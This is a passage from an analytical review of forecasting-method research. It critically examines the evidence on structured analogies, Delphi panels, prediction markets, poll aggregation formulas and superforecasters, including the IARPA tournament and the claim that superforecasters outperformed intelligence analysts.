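In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) applied structured analogies to quantities rather than conflicts. They asked experts to forecast the results of two schemes in an unnamed EU country. One gave students up to €400 towards a laptop. The other trained parents in internet safety and paid for two months of broadband. The government had made no forecasts for either scheme.

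Of the 300 experts invited, 55 took part. Twenty used unaided judgement, 20 used a simplified version of structured analogies, and ten formed a two-round Delphi panel. The other five met for three hours in a restaurant, where they recalled and rated analogies individually, then discussed them until they agreed on a forecast. The researchers call this an interaction group, but it involved no role-play.

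The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value. For example, if 15 percent of parents took the broadband offer and the forecast was 45 percent, the error is 200 percent.

| Question and outcome | Unaided judgement | Analogies | Delphi | Discussion group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who bought a laptop (87%) | 11.6 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Weeks until half had taken part (3.5) | 214.3 | 145.7 | 111.4 | 71.4 |
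| Parents trained (52.2%) | 46.9 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 5.4 |
| Parents certified (31.3%) | 56.2 | 44.1 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
| Parents who took broadband (15%) | 146.0 | 190.7 | 166.7 | 100.3 |
| Average | 95.0 | 87.0 | 69.4 | 43.3 |

The researchers conclude that analogies reduced error by 8.4 percent. That result depends on a single question, the number of weeks until half the students had taken part. On the other four questions, the average error was 72 percent with analogies and 65 percent without. On the weeks question, analogies helped only when compared with the less expert half of the unaided group, who missed by an average of 12 weeks. The more expert half missed by two weeks, while similarly expert people using analogies missed by five. Across all five questions, the more expert forecasters had an average error of 59 percent without analogies and 89 percent with them. This is the opposite of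 what the 2007 subgroup would suggest, although this comparison involves only 17 people.

The Delphi panel's first round gives an idea of how much of this is noise. Its members used unaided judgement, as did the 20 people in the unaided group, but their average error was 76 percent, compared with 95 percent for the unaided group. That 19-point difference between groups using the same method is more than twice the 8-point gap between analogies and unaided judgement.

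The discussion group's lead is larger, but it is also partly due to who was in the group. The researchers chose its members by judgement, and all five were highly expert, compared with eight of the 20 who used analogies alone. Before the discussion, the five had an average error of about 64 percent, against 87 percent for those 20, so they already had roughly half of their advantage. The discussion may have produced the rest, but this was one group of five people discussing two schemes.

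Nikolopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are small. They repeated part of the analysis ten times, leaving out a random tenth of the sample each time, and the same methods performed best. The ranking therefore did not depend on one or two forecasters, but this check cannot show whether it would hold for a third scheme.

The experiment also tested only part of the method. The experts rated their analogies and then made their own forecasts, whereas Green and Armstrong had an administrator make the forecasts. The experts recalled fewer than one analogy per scheme on average, so many were effectively using unaided judgement. Those who recalled two or three seemed more accurate, which fits the 2007 finding, but the researchers did not separate the effect of the analogies from differences between the people who could recall them and those who could not.

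### One space mission

Nikolopoulos also tested the simplified method on a large project, with Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, they gave business students a disguised description of a European mission to another planet. The mission cost at most £300 million, well below the €1 billion threshold they cite for a megaproject.

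The students answered three questions: how many of the mission's five scientific objectives it would achieve, whether it would find water, and whether it would capture close-up images. The researchers report that everybody answered the last two correctly, so the comparison depends only on the first, which had five possible answers and a chance rate of 20 percent.

Twelve of 53 students (23 percent) were right using unaided judgement, compared with 12 of 44 (27 percent) using analogies and four of seven discussion groups (57 percent). The percentage was higher with analogies than with unaided judgement only because fewer students took part the second time, as the number who were right did not change.

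The groups did better, but the design gave them several advantages. The same students used the three methods in a fixed order. They had five minutes for unaided judgement, 15 minutes for analogies two days later and, a week after they began, at least an hour for group discussion. By then they had seen the questions twice, and they had laptops and internet access. The description listed the mission's objectives in such detail that a search might have identified it. Seven groups is also a small sample. If each group had adopted the answer of a randomly chosen member with a 27 percent chance of being right, there would have been about a 9 percent chance that at least four of the seven were right.

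The form used for the analogies may also have influenced the students. It included a completed example, the Apollo moon landings, with a similarity rating of 8 and an outcome of 41 to 60 percent of objectives achieved. The correct answer for the mission was 61 to 80 percent.

The answers to the two easy questions are doubtful. The mission's objectives match those of Mars Express, which the European Space Agency launched in 2003 with a British lander, Beagle 2. Controllers never heard from Beagle 2 after it left for the surface, so its robotic arm sent back no close-up images. The orbiter detected water ice at the planet's south pole in 2004. If this was the mission, the answers that everyone supposedly got right look wrong, unless the researchers counted the orbiter's pictures and counted only liquid water.

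The two later experiments add little support for structured analogies. Both report a small gain over unaided judgement, but in one the gain comes from a single question and in the other from a change in the number of students. Together they cover two government schemes and one space mission, and neither had an administrator derive the forecasts. They were also not fully independent of the method's inventors, Green and Armstrong, whom Nikolopoulos and colleagues thank for comments on their paper.

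In a 2018 review cited by Litsiou and colleagues, Armstrong and Green nevertheless report a much larger benefit from structured analogies, an average error reduction of 40 percent across ten comparisons from three studies. In the 2007 experiment, the share of wrong forecasts fell from 68 to 54 percent, a reduction of 21 percent, and the special-events study found a reduction of 8.4 percent. A 40 percent reduction is close to what the 2007 press release reported for experts who could think of at least two analogies.

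## Delphi groups compared with other groups

The Delphi panel in the government-schemes experiment beat the people who worked alone, but there was only one panel, with ten members. Delphi has a much longer experimental record than role-play or structured analogies, and many separate research teams contributed to it.

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that tested Delphi against a control condition. According to *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog summary of the review, Rowe and Wright found 27 such studies in English-language journal articles and book chapters, and asked the original researchers to comment on how the review described their work.

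The simplest alternative to Delphi is to average the estimates of people who never communicate. Another is an ordinary discussion, in which people meet and agree on an answer. A nominal group falls between a discussion and a Delphi panel. Its members write down their own estimates, discuss them face to face, and then privately write final estimates, which the organiser combines. If the mayor used a nominal group for the bus strike question, the labour lawyers would argue in one room, but nobody would have to announce a final number in front of a senior colleague.

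The table gives the number of studies in which Delphi did better or worse than each rival. The figures for nominal groups come from the studies that Rowe and Wright name individually in their 2001 handbook chapter, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*.

| Rival to Delphi | Delphi better | Delphi worse | No clear difference | Sign test (two-sided p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate individuals | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0.013 |
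| Ordinary discussion group | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Nominal group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |

The sign test leaves out the ties. If Delphi and simple averaging were equally accurate, 14 studies would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2 about 1.3% of the time. So the case for Delphi over averaging looks fairly strong, the case over discussion is weak, and there is no case over nominal groups. Rowe and Wright still prefer Delphi to nominal groups because it is cheaper and the experts don't have to be in the same place.

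### What counted as a win

Delphi's gain in accuracy was statistically significant in only five of the 12 studies where it beat averaging. Two of the five are papers by Robert Erffmeyer and colleagues that may report the same data, and a third is an experiment by Rowe and Wright themselves. In five more studies, Delphi did better on most questions, or by a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the remaining two, it helped only under some conditions. In one, panels got better over the rounds at forecasting when an event would happen, but not whether it would. In the other, panels became more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it.

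Counting those last two as ties gives 10 to 2 (p = 0.04). Also treating the Erffmeyer papers as one study gives 9 to 2 (p = 0.07), and leaving out the reviewers' own experiment as well gives 8 to 2 (p = 0.11). Rowe and Wright's count is as defensible as any of these, but the p-value of 0.013 depends on it.

It also depends on there being few unpublished defeats, because a search of journals and books would have missed them. One more defeat would raise the p-value to 0.035, and two would raise it to 0.08. The 5 to 1 result against discussion groups does not hold up even if no studies are missing. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, dropped two of the studies behind it because they did not measure accuracy on numerical questions. That left 3 to 1, and four coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven more than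 half the time.

A count of wins also doesn't distinguish small improvements from large ones. The 2001 chapter gives no average reduction in error, and Rowe and Wright concede that the gains are not always large and may not justify the time and expense of running a panel.

Many studies measure the gain from Delphi by comparing a panel's last-round average with its first-round average. This keeps the people the same, but they might improve merely because they thought about the question again. Two studies checked this with control groups that answered repeatedly without seeing anyone else's estimates. The groups that got feedback did no better than these controls, and sometimes did worse. Rowe and Wright's own experiment was more encouraging. It gave some panelists the group's average, some the other panelists' reasons, and some no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less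 often, but their changes tended to be improvements, and their accuracy rose the most.

### Why the questions matter

When panelists move towards the group's average in a second round, the average can improve only if some move proportionally further than others. Suppose five experts estimate how many days a bus strike will last, and the true answer is 10. Three say 9, 10 and 11, and two say 20 and 25, so the average is 15. If all five move halfway towards that average, it stays at 15. If the three accurate experts keep their estimates and the other two move halfway, to 17.5 and 20, the average falls to 13.5. If the two inaccurate experts keep theirs and the other three move halfway, it rises to 16.5.

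Delphi should therefore work when the people who know most are also the least willing to change their answers. Rowe and Wright found this pattern in their experiment. But some of the panelists have to know something about the question, and most of the experiments used students. Many asked them almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Students who don't know Jupiter's size have no reason to stick to their first guess, and the average they move towards is also made up of guesses.

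Almanac questions also differ from forecasts in that their answers already exist. In Klaus Brockhoff's 1975 study, Delphi groups were more accurate than discussion groups on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts. Rowe and Wright note that the forecasts may have been harder, and this is only one study, but it suggests that results from almanac questions may not apply to forecasts.

### Sackman's critique

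The harshest criticism of Delphi came from RAND, where the method began. In *Delphi Assessment*, a report for the US Air Force, Harold Sackman (1974) drew on about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. He concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that governments and companies should stop using it until experiments had established its worth.

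Sackman's most important complaint was that hardly anyone had compared Delphi forecasts, such as a panel's median date for an invention, with what later happened. Researchers who tested accuracy mostly used almanac questions, which he thought had nothing important in common with long-range forecasts.

Sackman also argued that agreement among panelists proved little. In a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people looked at a fixed point of light in a dark room, where it seemed to drift. Alone, they gave very different estimates of how far it had moved. Once they heard each other's estimates, they soon converged, though the light had not moved. Sackman suspected that Delphi panels reached consensus in the same way, especially when the only feedback was the median. He also doubted that panelists thought hard. As a panelist, he answered a 207-item questionnaire in 65 minutes,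 or about 19 seconds per item.

Sackman found little evidence that experts gave better answers than anyone else. In a Canadian study of future home communication services, 25 housewives and 26 experts made much the same forecasts. Sackman's graduate students ranked future inventions in roughly the same order as a RAND expert panel, with a typical rank correlation of 0.70. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they measure agreement between groups rather than accuracy.

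Sackman described three early comparisons of Delphi with discussion groups, none of which is among the studies Rowe and Wright name for that tally. RAND ran the largest in 1968, with 14 groups of UCLA students and about 13,000 answers to almanac questions. Discussion made the estimates less accurate more often than not, though Sackman reports that the difference was not statistically significant. In a 1966 doctoral thesis by Robert Campbell, Delphi groups were better at forecasting 16 economic indicators, but Sackman objected that the discussion groups had no leader and had to follow a fixed timetable. The third study, from 1970, asked for estimates about a complex software project, and the groups that met face to face did substantially better. Adding all three would make the tally 7 to 2 in Delphi's favor, which is still not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

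Some of Sackman's criticism went too far. He complained that Delphi panels were not random samples, but a panel can forecast well without representing any population. He also misread a study in which two expert groups separately forecast the same 55 developments. For events expected before 1990, the gaps between the groups' median dates had a standard deviation of 3.54 years, and Sackman concluded that each group's date could be off by seven years in either direction. But these gaps reflect the errors of both groups. If the errors are independent and equally large, each group's standard deviation is 3.54 / √2, or 2.5 years, and its margin is about five years, which is still wide for events less than about 20 years away.

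Sackman admitted that his verdict on Delphi's applications was suggested rather than proven. Brian Twiss, a writer on technological forecasting, thought it lacked empirical support, according to Peter O'Brien, who reviewed Delphi's development. O'Brien also reports that Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, completely rejected Sackman's criticisms but accepted that many others were justified.

### Whether laboratory Delphi is Delphi

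A better defense of Delphi is that the experiments did not test it properly. Rowe and Wright write that researchers used students instead of experts, asked trivia instead of meaningful questions, and gave participants averages instead of reasons as feedback, so some of the procedures were "barely Delphis at all."

If that is right, neither the defeats nor the victories are evidence about real Delphi, because they came from the same kind of experiment. The blog summary says that none of the 27 designs followed the classical procedure, and the 2001 chapter says that experimenters always skipped the open first round, in which panelists raise the issues they think matter. Excluding the simplified versions would remove every comparison behind Delphi's 12 to 2 record against simple averaging.

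It is reasonable to hope that Delphi in its full form would win by more, since even the simplified versions in these experiments won 12 comparisons out of 14. There is some evidence for this. Panels did better on subjects they knew, and feedback with reasons worked better than feedback without them. But Rowe and Wright also cite research suggesting that expertise is of limited value in forecasting. The experiments simplified Delphi's rivals as well. Real committees contain people who know the subject, care about the result and have some idea whose opinion to trust, and Rowe and Wright accept that such a group might do better by meeting than by using Delphi.

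The ideal version of Delphi may also be rare outside the laboratory. Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory*, concluded that practical applications, like the experiments, typically gave panelists inadequate feedback. If so, the simplified experiments are a fair guide to Delphi as organisations often run it, and claims that an ideal version would do better rest on theory.

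### Four methods in one laboratory

Graefe and Armstrong ran the most direct comparison. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods: ordinary meetings, nominal groups, two-round Delphi and prediction markets. Nearly all the groups had four to six members. Each group answered ten factual questions by estimating a percentage, given an earlier figure. For example, they estimated the percentage of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1 percent in 1900.

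Graefe and Armstrong asked eight specialists beforehand, including Green and Rowe, which methods would do best. The specialists' estimates put Delphi first, followed by markets, nominal groups and meetings. None of the specialists expected meetings to beat any of the other three.

The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column gives the improvement over the average of the group's own estimates before interacting. The researchers collected those earlier estimates for only six of the market groups and none of the meetings.

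| Method | Average error | Improvement over averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0.17 |
| Meetings | 7.21 | – |

Delphi was the most accurate of the four methods, as the specialists had expected, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. Delphi's average lead of 1.59 points over meetings came from two questions, on overweight children and on households with a computer. It was more accurate than meetings on five of the ten questions and less accurate on the other five, and a paired t-test across all ten gives a p-value of about 0.3. The markets were significantly worse than meetings on three questions and significantly better on none. However, these markets were a poor test of the method because each had about six traders who had just watched a training video, and the larger tournaments gave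 different results.

Most of Delphi's benefit came from averaging. Its final answers were 3.6 points closer to the truth than its members' first individual estimates, and averaging those first estimates would have produced about 3.1 points of that improvement. The remaining half point was statistically significant on a one-sided test. But Graefe and Armstrong used the median for Delphi's final answer and the mean for the first estimates, and a median is less sensitive to extreme estimates. Some of the half point may be due to using the median rather than to the second round.

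Under Rowe and Wright's counting method, this experiment is another win for Delphi over averaging, although Delphi did better by only half a percentage point. Adding it would bring the tally to 13 to 2 and lower the p-value from 0.013 to 0.007.

Graefe and Armstrong's finding of no significant overall difference is more credible because they had favoured Delphi. Three years earlier, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) had concluded in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* that Delphi should be used more widely. Graefe and Armstrong point out that the task limited what Delphi could add, since the students had much the same general knowledge and therefore little to teach each other. The task also suited meetings, because no one in the room was anyone else's boss. Both points are fair reasons to repeat the experiment with experts who know different things, but they don't show what it would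 find.

Few researchers have done so. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, a doctoral thesis that also reports the laboratory results, describes a field experiment in which markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term forecasts. The government-schemes experiment by Nikolopoulos and colleagues used real experts and real outcomes, but had only one Delphi panel and one discussion group.

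More recent work has moved away from testing methods against each other, as Rowe and Wright had urged. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) tested how a group's size and the diversity of its opinions affect people's willingness to revise a forecast. It did not use live groups, because such experiments are hard to organise and control and usually too small to detect much. Group size changed how often people revised their forecasts but not how much the revisions improved them.

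## Prediction markets, polls and skilled forecasters in the US intelligence tournament

Most laboratory tests of Delphi used almanac questions, and the role-play experiments covered nine conflicts. Researchers have much better data on prediction markets and polls, because thousands of people in one tournament forecast hundreds of real events before anyone knew the outcomes.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015 to find better ways of collecting and combining people's probability judgements. Five research programmes competed, each with its own forecasters and methods. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

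### The questions and the scoring

The intelligence community selected the questions. They covered subjects such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe, according to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) in *Forecasting Tournaments*. Over four seasons of about nine months each, 482 questions resolved. The median question stayed open for 82 days, and half lasted between 40 and 153 days, so the tournament is mostly a test of forecasting over weeks and months.

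The project used the 0-to-2 Brier scale to score each person's latest forecast on every day a question was open, then averaged the daily scores. Daily scoring rewards people who notice news quickly as well as people who predict events far in advance.

It also has a flaw, as Leech and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research (2022) point out in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. Suppose the mayor asks on Monday morning whether the bus drivers will strike by the end of Tuesday. A forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a strike starting on Monday, a 20 percent chance of one starting on Tuesday, and a 60 percent chance of no strike, so the honest forecast is 40 percent. But if the drivers strike on Monday, the question closes and Monday's forecast makes up the whole score. Otherwise it makes up only half. The forecaster would therefore get the best expected score by saying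 50 percent on Monday.

Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best formulas beat the simple average of a control group by 60 percent and the other research programmes by 40 percent. The programmes differed in whom they recruited, how they trained their forecasters and how they combined the forecasts, so those margins don't show which method works best. The project's experiments on its own forecasters are more informative.

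### How the project chose superforecasters

The project recruited forecasters through professional societies, research institutes, alumni associations and word of mouth. More than 80 percent were men. They needed at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests before they started, so even the ordinary forecasters were unusually educated and motivated.

At the end of each season, the project ranked the forecasters within each experimental condition and invited the top 2 percent to become superforecasters. It ranked people in polls by Brier score and people in markets by how much play money they had made. The project gave poll forecasters the average score for any question they skipped, so nobody could reach the top by answering two or three easy questions well.

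Some people in any top 2 percent will have been lucky, so their scores should get worse the next year. Tetlock and colleagues informally asked other experts what would happen, and some predicted this decline, but it did not occur. However, the project had also given the superforecasters a title and put them in teams with other top forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how well superforecasters would have done without the label, or how well ordinary forecasters would have done with it.

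Atanasov and colleagues compared the rankings of ordinary forecasters who stayed in the same system for two seasons. The correlation between their ranks in the two seasons was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. Skill persisted, but luck made one season's ranking a noisy measure of it.

Even so, the top traders' skill carried over from the market to polls. When the project moved them into polls the following season, they did about as well as people who had qualified through polls. Superforecasters in their second year or later did better than these newcomers, which could be because they had more practice or because the project had had more time to weed out people who had only been lucky.

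### Markets against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports an experiment from the second and third seasons that randomly assigned people to a prediction market, a poll in which they worked alone, or a poll in which they worked in teams of up to 15. Superforecasters took no part in this comparison, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The traders used play money and dealt directly with each other, as on a stock exchange, and the market's forecast for each day was the last price before midnight.

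In both seasons, the market was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market when the researchers combined the forecasts with a weighted formula. In Scientific American, Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10 to 20 percent. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

So the ranking of the two methods depended on how the researchers combined the poll forecasts.

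### What the formula does

The formula has three steps. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, writes out a version of it.

The first step drops old forecasts. People often forecast once and never update, so a plain average includes forecasts made before the latest news. The formula keeps only the most recent forecasts on each question, which for ordinary teams in the fourth season meant the latest 20 percent.

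The second step gives more weight to some people than to others. In Martin's version, each person's weight is

c^γ × f^δ

where c is a score for accuracy on questions that have already resolved, f is a score for how often the person has updated on the current question, and the exponents γ and δ set how much each one matters. Both scores run from 0.1 to 1. In the fourth season, the most accurate ordinary forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. Atanasov wrote that a record on about 20 questions was enough to be useful. People's own ratings of their expertise were not, since self-described experts were not reliably more accurate.

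The third step pushes the average away from 50 percent. If p is the weighted average, the final forecast is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

and any a above 1 makes it more extreme.

Suppose the mayor has five forecasts of a bus strike. Two, at 20 and 30 percent, date from before the union's members voted. The other three, at 60, 70 and 80 percent, came in this week. The simple average is 52 percent. Dropping the two old forecasts raises it to 70 percent. If the person who said 80 has an excellent record and gets four times the weight of each of the others, the average rises to 75 percent. The last step, with *a* set at 1.5, raises that to 84 percent.

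The last step makes sense when forecasters have different information. Suppose a strike seems as likely as not, and then three forecasters each learn a different fact that alone justifies a forecast of 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent, but someone who knew all three facts should forecast about 93 percent, provided the facts are independent. If all three had learned the same fact, 70 percent would be right. The best value of a therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and researchers have to estimate that value from past questions. The project used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters in the fourth season.

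A formula with this many adjustable settings can look good just because someone adjusted it to fit the answers. Atanasov and colleagues write that, to guard against this, the project fixed the settings at the start of each season using only data from earlier seasons. This helps, but it does not cover the choice of which formula to report, and the project tried several. The earlier seasons also had the same sponsor and the same kinds of questions, so the settings may not suit other subjects.

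Martin, who was not part of the project, reused its data on 303 yes-or-no questions and expected more elaborate statistical models to beat the formula, but they did not. The formula did best at telling events that happened from events that didn't, using settings Martin took unchanged from earlier research. Martin did not compare the formula with a market or a plain average, and treated nearly 700,000 forecasts as separate cases although they concern only 303 events.

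### Asking traders what they believed

The 2017 experiment compared different people with different information, since traders can see the market price. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) removed both differences by having the same people do both tasks. In the third season, 535 traders had to state the probability of an event before they could place an order on it. The researchers then applied the formula to these stated beliefs, with settings from an earlier year, and compared the result with the market price on 113 yes-or-no questions.

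| Forecast from the same traders | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20 percent of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by track record | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed away from 50 percent | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the full formula | 0.210 |

Nearly all the improvement came from dropping old forecasts and weighting people by their records. Pushing the average outward added little.

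With the full formula, the stated beliefs scored 7.5 percent better than the market price. Dana and colleagues give the figure as 12 percent, which does not match their own scores. The beliefs' advantage over the market price is small in practice, like always giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6 percent instead of 66.3 percent. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and its effect size, the average gap in scores divided by how much that gap varied between questions, was 0.14.

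Averaging the price with the stated beliefs gave the same score as the beliefs alone, 0.210, but this time the improvement over the price alone was statistically significant (p = 0.004, effect size 0.27). This is because the combination was slightly better than the price on 85 percent of the questions, while the beliefs beat the price by a lot on some questions and lost by a lot on others. The questions covered fewer than 113 independent events, since at least five were about Syria and at least four about North Korea. The combination's improvement could remain significant despite some overlap of this kind.

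The stated beliefs were more accurate than the market price in the first half of the time a question was open, scoring 0.232 against 0.271. In the second half, the price was slightly more accurate. Dana and colleagues found no support for two possible explanations of the price's lower early accuracy: that traders don't want to tie up their money for months, and that early orders often find no match and so never affect the price.

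The experiment shows that the market price did not reflect everything the traders knew. It does not show that a poll could replace the market, because the traders saw the latest price and the current offers before they stated their beliefs. Those beliefs may have been accurate partly because of the market.

### A better market

In these two experiments, traders could buy only if someone else wanted to sell, so the price on unpopular questions could stay the same even after relevant news came out. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market that avoids this problem by having a computer program quote a price at all times and adjust it after every trade. In the project's version, buying 100 shares of a new contract priced at $50 moved the price to $59.87.

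In the third season, the project randomly assigned traders to one of the two types of market, and eventually had about 750 in each. Hanson's market scored 0.211 on 147 questions, 14 percent better than the ordinary market's 0.245 (p = 0.024). Its advantage tended to be larger on questions with few traders, though the pattern was weak.

In the 2017 result, the polls beat the ordinary market by 10 to 20 percent, but a better-designed market would have closed much or all of that gap. The polls won at least partly because the market had too few traders for its design.

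The project also did not test markets in which people risk their own money. Atanasov wrote in 2016 or soon after that thousands of traders with strong financial incentives might do better than the hundreds he had studied. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* that its superforecasters beat a large real-money market at forecasting central bank decisions. The company has an obvious interest in that result, and the comparison covers one narrow subject, with many days of forecasts for each meeting.

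### Small crowds of superforecasters

By the fourth season, the project had enough superforecasters to put some in a market and others in team polls. Atanasov and colleagues compared them with ordinary forecasters on the same 136 questions. The markets, which were of Hanson's type, had 122 superforecasters and 404 ordinary forecasters, and the team polls had 139 superforecasters and 430 ordinary forecasters.

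| How the forecasts were collected and combined | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team poll, full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The choice of forecasters made the biggest difference. Superforecasters scored between 20 and 27 percent better than ordinary forecasters in every row, although there were only about a third as many of them. Their simple average beat the ordinary forecasters' full formula. So did the simple average of any two of the ten superforecaster teams that the researchers tried, even though two teams had fewer than 30 people, compared with 430 ordinary forecasters. Averaged over markets and polls, the superforecasters' advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

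The effect sizes were still small, at about 0.15, because scores varied far more between questions than between groups. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster would score 0.203 by always giving the correct answer a probability of 68 percent, and 0.156 by always giving it 72 percent.

The superforecasters' advantage came from discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. They were no better calibrated than ordinary forecasters. In both groups, events given a 70 percent chance happened close to 70 percent of the time. So a rival could not catch up just by making all its forecasts a bit bolder or more cautious.

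However, the 20 to 27 percent advantage reflects more than talent. Most ordinary forecasters (62 percent) had joined that season, while nearly all the superforecasters had at least a year's practice. The superforecasters also had better teammates and a reputation to protect. Better teammates cannot explain the whole gap, because superforecasters also did 20 percent better in the market, where everyone worked alone. But the project never compared them with equally experienced people who had narrowly missed selection, so the effect of choosing good forecasters cannot be separated from the effects of practice and status.

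The choice between a market and a poll mattered much less. With the full formula, polls scored 6 percent better than the market among ordinary forecasters and 10 percent better among superforecasters. Across both groups, polls led by 0.015 (standard error 0.010, p = 0.13). Atanasov and colleagues call this a tie, but the data are also consistent with polls being better by as much as 0.035, a useful margin.

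The comparison among superforecasters is weaker evidence than the one among ordinary forecasters, because the project did not assign superforecasters at random. Of the 107 who had been active the season before, 85 chose polls, and those who had just earned the title by trading went to the market. Much of the polls' lead among superforecasters came from the last step of the formula, which moves forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. When Atanasov and colleagues applied the same step to their market prices, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, compared with 0.156 for the poll.

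The full formula improved the ordinary forecasters' polls by 11 percent and the superforecasters' polls by 6 percent. Earlier estimates were larger. Tetlock and colleagues had attributed a 35 percent gain over simple averaging to formulas, compared with about 10 percent each for recruiting good forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets. In Dana's experiment the gain was 26 percent. The formula probably has less to correct when forecasters work in teams and when the simple average already uses only each person's latest forecast, as it did in the fourth season.

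These estimates do not fully separate the effect of who is forecasting from the effect of aggregation, because the formula's second step is also a way of selecting people. The formula counts the best forecaster 16 times as much as the median one, which is partway to asking only the superforecasters. Weighting forecasters this way and asking only superforecasters both require a record of past accuracy on similar questions.

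### The claim about intelligence analysts

The best-known finding from the tournament is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by about 30 percent, even though the analysts could read classified information. It first appeared publicly in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on 1 November 2013. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the "top forecasters" had done about 30 percent better than the average for analysts.

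This comparison was already odd, because the best members of almost any group will beat the average member of another, and the best analysts presumably beat the average analyst too.

Others repeated the claim in stronger forms. Penn Today reported that the superforecasters' combined forecasts had outperformed the intelligence community's by about 30 percent. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a paper for Good Judgment, put the margin at over 30 percent on the same events.

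The usual source for comparing the tournament's forecasters with intelligence analysts is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and three colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of the intelligence agencies' own prediction market, in which analysts traded, on 139 questions from the third season. The market was a rare source of numerical forecasts from analysts, who normally express uncertainty in phrases such as "a fair chance", as Stastny and Lehner (2018) note in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. The market's average Brier score was 0.23, while the project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7 percent better.

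That method was a formula, not a group of superforecasters. It combined poll forecasts from ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, weighted them by past accuracy and other characteristics, and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. Leech and Yagudin also described it as a group of superforecasters at first, but corrected their review after a reader objected and Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

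Goldstein's other comparisons are much less favourable to the volunteers, as Leech and Yagudin emphasise. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the simple average of the project's forecasters did notably worse. So the volunteers did worse than the analysts, about as well or much better, depending on how the researchers combined the volunteers' forecasts. The analysts' forecasts were combined in only one way, through a market with apparently little trading.

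Leech and Yagudin conclude that part of the 34.7 percent gap came from the formula rather than from the forecasters, because the formula would also have improved the analysts' accuracy, perhaps by a lot. They do not say how much of the gap it would have closed. When a reader pressed Yagudin for a figure, he replied that "likely partly" was about as much as the existing research could support.

All the superforecasters were in polls that season, so the project's best formula could use their forecasts but its market could not. Yagudin is therefore not quite right to assume that the formula and the market drew on more or less the same people. In the fourth season, the formula beat a market of the same type by only 6 percent when applied to ordinary forecasters, but by 27 percent when applied to superforecasters. The superforecasters, and the weight that the formula gave to people like them,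 may therefore account for more of the 34.7 percent than Leech and Yagudin suggest.

That still does not show that volunteers forecast better than analysts. The project had spent two seasons finding its most accurate forecasters, while Goldstein's study did not select analysts for accuracy. A fair test would have picked the top 2 percent of analysts in the same way, or at least weighted analysts by their past accuracy.

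Two smaller problems also favour the project. Goldstein and his colleagues picked the best of about 20 methods after seeing the results, although they report that several others were within 2 percent of it. The flaw in daily scoring also rewarded the poll forecasters for overstating the chance of events that would close a question early, an incentive that traders in neither market had.

It is also unclear how well the analysts in the market represented their profession. *Too soon to tell* (2019), a commentary on Stastny and Lehner's study, points out that they were volunteers and a small part of the profession, so they may have been better than average at giving probabilities. On the other hand, Christian Ruhl, who has written about forecasting platforms for governments, noted in a comment on the review that analysts are specialists and that nobody knows how many were forecasting outside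 their field, as an expert on the Horn of Africa would be if asked about the price of the rouble.

### Good Judgment's reply

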